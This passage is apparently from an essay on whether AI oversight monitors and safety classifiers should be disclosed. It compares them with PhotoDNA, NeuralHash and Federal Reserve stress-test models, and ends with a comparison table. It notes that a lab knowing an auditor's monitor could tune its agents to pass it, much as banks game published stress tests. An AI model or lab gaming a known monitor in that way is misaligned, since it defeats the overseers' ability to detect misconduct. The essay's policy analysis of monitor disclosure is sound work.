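How long the programs stayed secret depended mostly on where they ran. Microsoft gave PhotoDNA to a limited number of organisations, each of which had signed an agreement and had a reason to keep its licence, while Apple put NeuralHash on all its recent phones. A company that ships an oversight model inside a product should therefore assume it has published the model, whatever the licence terms.

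Both programs have an advantage over a monitor because they look for particular pictures that someone has already identified. The list of codes for those pictures can stay secret and grow every day, even after the program leaks. A monitor has to recognise new misconduct, and most of the information it uses to do so is in the model and its instructions.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models back

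The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It invents a scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices and so on, and uses its own models to project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and the Federal Reserve measures it as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The requirement includes a buffer:

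buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 4%. A small change in one model can cost a large bank billions of dollars, so banks are eager to see the models.

For years, banks saw only part of the Federal Reserve's stress test models. The Fed's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) gives three reasons for not releasing everything. Banks could change their businesses to get better test results without becoming safer. They might all move into the assets that do well in the models, so that one shock would hurt them all. And they might copy the official models and stop developing their own, which would create a "model monoculture" in which every bank overlooked the same risks.

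A bank can legally game a published stress-test model. Suppose it has $50 billion in each of two kinds of loan, A and B. Under the official model, a recession would cause losses of 8% on A and 5% on B, but the true figure for B is 10%.

| Loans held | Loss in the model | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion of A, $50 billion of B | $6.5 billion | $9.0 billion |
| $20 billion of A, $80 billion of B | $5.6 billion | $9.6 billion |

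A bank that moves $30 billion from A to B looks safer in the test but becomes more fragile. If every large bank does the same, they will all hold too much of B when the recession comes.

In 2019 the Federal Reserve compromised by publishing some information about its stress-test models. It released important equations, the main variables, the loss rates the models estimated for various groups of loans, and portfolios of hypothetical loans with their projected losses. Outsiders could see how the models behaved without having access to the full models. A lab could do something similar by publishing its monitor's verdicts on a set of hypothetical records.

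The Federal Reserve also refused to tell banks anything about the test that it didn't tell the public. It did give vetted outsiders a closer look, through a small council of academics it set up in 2012 to advise it on checking the models. It had been more open about results than about methods from the beginning. Before the first test in 2009, many analysts warned that publishing loss estimates for individual banks would destabilise them, but the Federal Reserve found that publication increased confidence.

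### The lesson of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Opponents of full disclosure could point to a stress test used by an earlier regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). The test set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant companies that supported much of the American mortgage market. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, describe it as fully disclosed and a spectacular failure. The government had to take over both companies in 2008. When the Federal Reserve asked for comments on its own disclosure plans in December 2017, one commenter blamed full disclosure for making OFHEO's test ineffective.

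A later version of the study, *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, supports a narrower explanation. OFHEO never updated the part of the model that predicted mortgage performance, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. A secret model with those two faults would also have failed. Disclosure may still be partly to blame if publishing the model in a formal rule made it harder to change, but that difficulty would come from the rulemaking procedure. A lab could publish its monitor's instructions and still change them every week.

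### The disclosure of 2025 and the final rules

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would make the stress test more transparent, and the same month banking industry groups sued for further transparency and a say in the rules. According to *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*, the two sides paused the case in May 2025 after the Fed agreed to disclose its models in full. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes and regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to get them. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her complaints about the old system, including large swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal.

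On 24 October 2025, the Federal Reserve published its bank stress test models together with a proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The documents cover 21 component models and give their equations, variables and coefficients, their known limitations, and the alternatives that staff considered. Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish the models every year, ask for comments on the scenario and on any important change to a model, and answer substantive comments on a model change before making it. It expected better models, fairer treatment and fewer surprises for banks planning ahead.

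Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he repeats the older worries about gaming and monoculture and adds others that apply well to AI. One is that feedback will be lopsided, because banks will object to whatever raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about whatever lowers them. If a model overstates losses on five kinds of loan by $2 billion each and understates them on five others by the same amount, the errors cancel out. But if the banks report only the overstatements and the regulator corrects them, the total loss estimate will be $10 billion too low.

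Customers complain when a safety classifier blocks a harmless request, but almost nobody complains when it lets a harmful one through. Vetted auditors who look for both kinds of error help correct for this one-sided feedback.

Barr also objected that the regulator had published the models before asking whether it should, so it could not take them back if the comments showed that disclosure did more harm than good. Barr calculated that changes to three groups of models would raise projected capital by about $115 billion, and doubted that changes to a fourth would offset this for long. The regulator expected no material change in overall requirements.

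The new process has already delayed changes to banks' capital buffers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first use public comments to correct its models, as Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports. Governor Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), arguing that the buffers were out of date and that this was the stagnation he had predicted in his earlier dissent.

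The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they include the yearly comments on scenarios and models and the averaging of results over two years. The rules stayed close to the 2025 proposal, though *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) traces two late additions to comments. According to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), the averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year.

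The buffers have not yet moved, so nobody can say how much the banks will game the published models. The first useful evidence should come from 2027 onwards, if banks start shifting towards assets whose risks the models underestimate. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, would prefer the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. That would remove much of the reason for gaming. Similarly, an AI auditor could use a widely known monitor to look for problems without making a lab's permission to release a model depend on the monitor's results.

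### Who corresponds to the bank?

In bank stress tests, the regulator owns the model and the banks being tested want to see it. With oversight models, the lab usually owns the monitor and the examiner wants to see it. The Federal Reserve argues that those judged by a model shouldn't know exactly how it works. For a lab's monitor, that means the lab's agents, and for a safety classifier, it means customers. The argument supports keeping the details from both groups, but it gives a lab no reason to refuse an auditor.

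The comparison with bank stress tests applies much more directly when the auditor owns the model. A lab that knew how an auditor's monitor worked could tune its agents to pass, just as a bank that knows the Federal Reserve's model can rearrange its loans. Auditors who build their own oversight models have the same three reasons as the Federal Reserve to keep them from the labs. One is the worry about monoculture, since a lab might copy the auditor's monitor and stop improving its own.

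One of the banks' arguments does apply to AI labs. A company whose costs depend on a secret model can't tell whether the model is fair. If a regulator fined a lab or blocked a release based on results from its own monitor, the lab would have a strong claim to see the evidence and to have someone independent check the monitor, though neither would require giving the lab the monitor's weights.

### The precedents side by side

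| Case | Who saw what | What they gained | What they lost | Difference from an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack, 1993 | Five cleared experts saw the full design for about five weeks | A correct public verdict on the cipher | Nothing known | The design was fixed, and reviewers could calculate the cost of trying every key |
| Skipjack, from 1998 | Everyone saw the full design | A much better idea of the safety margin | The secrecy of some NSA design techniques | A secret key still protected users |
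| Antivirus software | Anyone can query the scanners; companies share samples and verdicts | Faster repairs and common rules for testing | Scanners copy each other's errors, and criminals can test against them | Makers receive a constant supply of real cases they missed |
| PhotoDNA | Vetted organisations use the program under licence | Wide use against known images | Full secrecy, after a copy leaked | It matches known pictures and does not judge new conduct |
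| NeuralHash | In effect, anyone with a recent Apple device | Early public knowledge of a weakness | Confidence in a plan that Apple later dropped | It ran on customers' devices, while monitors usually run on the lab's servers |
| Federal Reserve models | The public saw summaries from 2019 and the full models from October 2025 | Outside comments, and easier planning for banks | Out-of-date buffers until 2027; the extent of gaming is still unknown | The examiner owns the model, and the companies it judges want to see it |
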